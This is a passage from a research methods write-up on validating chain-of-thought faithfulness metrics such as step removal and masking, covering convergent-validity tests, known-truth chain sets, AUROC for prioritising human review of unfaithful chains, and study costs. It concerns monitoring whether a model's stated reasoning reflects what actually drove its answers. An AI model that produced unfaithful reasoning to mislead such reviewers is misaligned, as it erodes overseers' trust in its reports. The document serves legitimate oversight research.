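In Result B, step removal and text-edit sensitivity correlate at 0.60, or 0.73 after correcting for their reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.85. If those reliabilities are exact, the upper limit of the corrected correlation is about 0.79 with 600 chains and 0.86 with 100. The larger study would therefore show no problem by these cutoffs, although step removal clearly fails Campbell and Fiske's third criterion. The cutoffs are mainly for studies with a single method, and they test only whether two measures are distinguishable. Step removal could be distinguishable from general sensitivity and still measure general sensitivity better than faithfulness.

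A low correlation doesn't prove that two metrics measure different traits either. Rönkkö and Cho imagine two thermometers, one that works only above freezing and one that works only below. Both measure temperature, but their readings correlate at only about 0.45. Two faithfulness metrics could have the same relationship if one responds only when the model's confidence is low and the other only when it is high, and a scatter plot would show this.

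The researchers should repeat the main comparisons separately for right and wrong answers, and for short and long chains. They should also compare chains where the model was equally confident before any edits, because easy questions may have caused the reversed results for step removal. A factor model of all nine scores is worth trying, but it may not give a stable answer, so the conclusions shouldn't depend on it.

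Step removal also allows a comparison within each chain. For a chain of ten steps, deletion and masking each produce ten values, one per step, and the researchers can correlate the two lists. Confidence, chain length and question difficulty are the same for all ten steps, so they can't produce this correlation. A step's position still could, if the last step always matters most. Zhang and colleagues faced a similar problem and checked whether each simulated person's behavior matched that person's own questionnaire better than anyone else's. The researchers could similarly check whether a chain's deletion values match its own masking values better than they match the masking values of other ten-step chains.

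### A test against known reasoning

The matrix can show that step removal agrees with other measures, but all of them could be wrong about faithfulness. The last part of the study therefore uses chains whose faithfulness is known from how the researchers made them. One set could come from the code-word task, in which the answer reveals the number the model reached. Another could use edited models, as in Causal Diagnosticity, with multi-step explanations and each pair scored on both edited copies. Within each set, faithful and unfaithful chains should have the same share of right answers.

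People who had no part in designing the metric should build these sets after its settings are final. Otherwise the designers may keep adjusting the metric until it passes. Choosing among metrics by their results has the same effect on a smaller scale. Jia and colleagues kept the metrics that ranked two models as expected. This is a sensible way to choose, but the chosen metrics then need fresh evidence, such as the code-repair experiments the researchers ran later.

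With 200 faithful and 200 unfaithful chains, an AUROC of 0.70 has a confidence interval of about 0.65 to 0.75. With 50 of each, the interval is about 0.60 to 0.80. Whether an AUROC of 0.70 is good enough depends on how the metric is used. Suppose that 20% of the developer's chains are unfaithful and that scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups. About half of the chains the reviewer reads would then be unfaithful, compared with 20% if the developer picked them at random. But the reviewer would see only 13% of all the unfaithful chains. Step removal would therefore make the reviewer's time more productive, but it would be far too inaccurate to certify the chains that nobody read.

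### From results to claims

| Pattern of results | What the developer may claim |
|---|---|
| Scores agree across methods, exceed the correlations with other traits, and pass both known-truth sets | Step removal ranks these models' chains by faithfulness on this kind of question |
| Scores agree across methods but correlate just as strongly with sensitivity to edits | Step removal measures something that the methods share, which may be sensitivity |
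| Step removal agrees with other text edits but not with masking or judges | It measures how answers respond to edited text |
| It agrees with masking but not with judges, and fails the known-truth sets | It measures reliance on the chain |
| It passes one known-truth set but fails the other and the matrix | It detects the kind of unfaithfulness in that set |
| It passes the matrix but fails both known-truth sets | Nothing about faithfulness yet |
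| It passes only for right answers | It ranks chains when someone has already confirmed the answer |
| It ranks chains in reverse | Nothing yet, but the reversed scale is a hypothesis for a new study |
| Reliability is low or the intervals are wide | Nothing in either direction |

If the result holds only for right answers, the metric would be unsuitable for choosing which chains to read, because the developer's reviewer doesn't know which answers are right. It could still help a developer who tests models on questions with an answer key.

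If step removal passes the matrix test but fails on cases where the reasoning is known, the researchers have to work out which result to believe. The constructed chains may test a part of faithfulness that the claim doesn't cover, or the edits to the model may not have worked. If neither is true, the result from the known cases should take priority, because an unmeasured influence could have produced the agreement in the matrix.

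When two measures overlap too much, Rönkkö and Cho suggest first asking whether the two concepts really differ, then looking for faults in the measurement model, and finally collecting different data. This order would suit the second row of the table. In their example, a sample contains only blond men and dark-haired women, so nobody could separate the effects of hair color and sex. A sample in which every unfaithful chain comes from an easily disturbed model would have the same fault.

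### Cost and smaller designs

The judges in this study would cost only about $310 at the price Young paid, which was $48.99 for a judge to label 10,276 chains, or about half a cent each. That estimate covers 64,800 calls, with two judges each rating three traits six times for 1,800 chains. More complicated judge scores cost more. Li and colleagues, for example, paid a dollar per concept.

If the average chain has ten steps, step removal needs about 18,000 short computations and masking needs another 18,000. Unlearning would need 18,000 short training runs, so masking is the better choice here. For comparison, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* took about 1,050 hours on high-end graphics processors. The most expensive part is probably the human work of building and checking the known-truth sets.

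A smaller study can omit the judges and the third trait. Applying deletion and masking to both real steps and irrelevant sentences gives four scores, which can test the first three Campbell and Fiske criteria. Researchers can also apply a resource-intensive method to only a random subset of the chains. With 200 chains, a correlation of 0.35 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.22 to 0.47, which is precise enough to detect a large failure.

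Existing data can replace some of the new data collection. Young has published labels from all three classifiers for chains by 12 open-weight models, so anyone with a new metric could compare it with them. FaithCoT-Bench has expert labels for 1,304 chains, though some chains come from closed models, which rules out masking for those. Anyone who reuses these data should check what the labels mean against the raw answers, as Angdembay and colleagues did.

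The easiest useful test is to delete irrelevant sentences, as well as the real steps, in an experiment that someone is running anyway. This can't validate step removal, because it uses only one method. But if deleting irrelevant sentences gives nearly the same score as deleting real steps, the researchers can stop before running the rest of the study.
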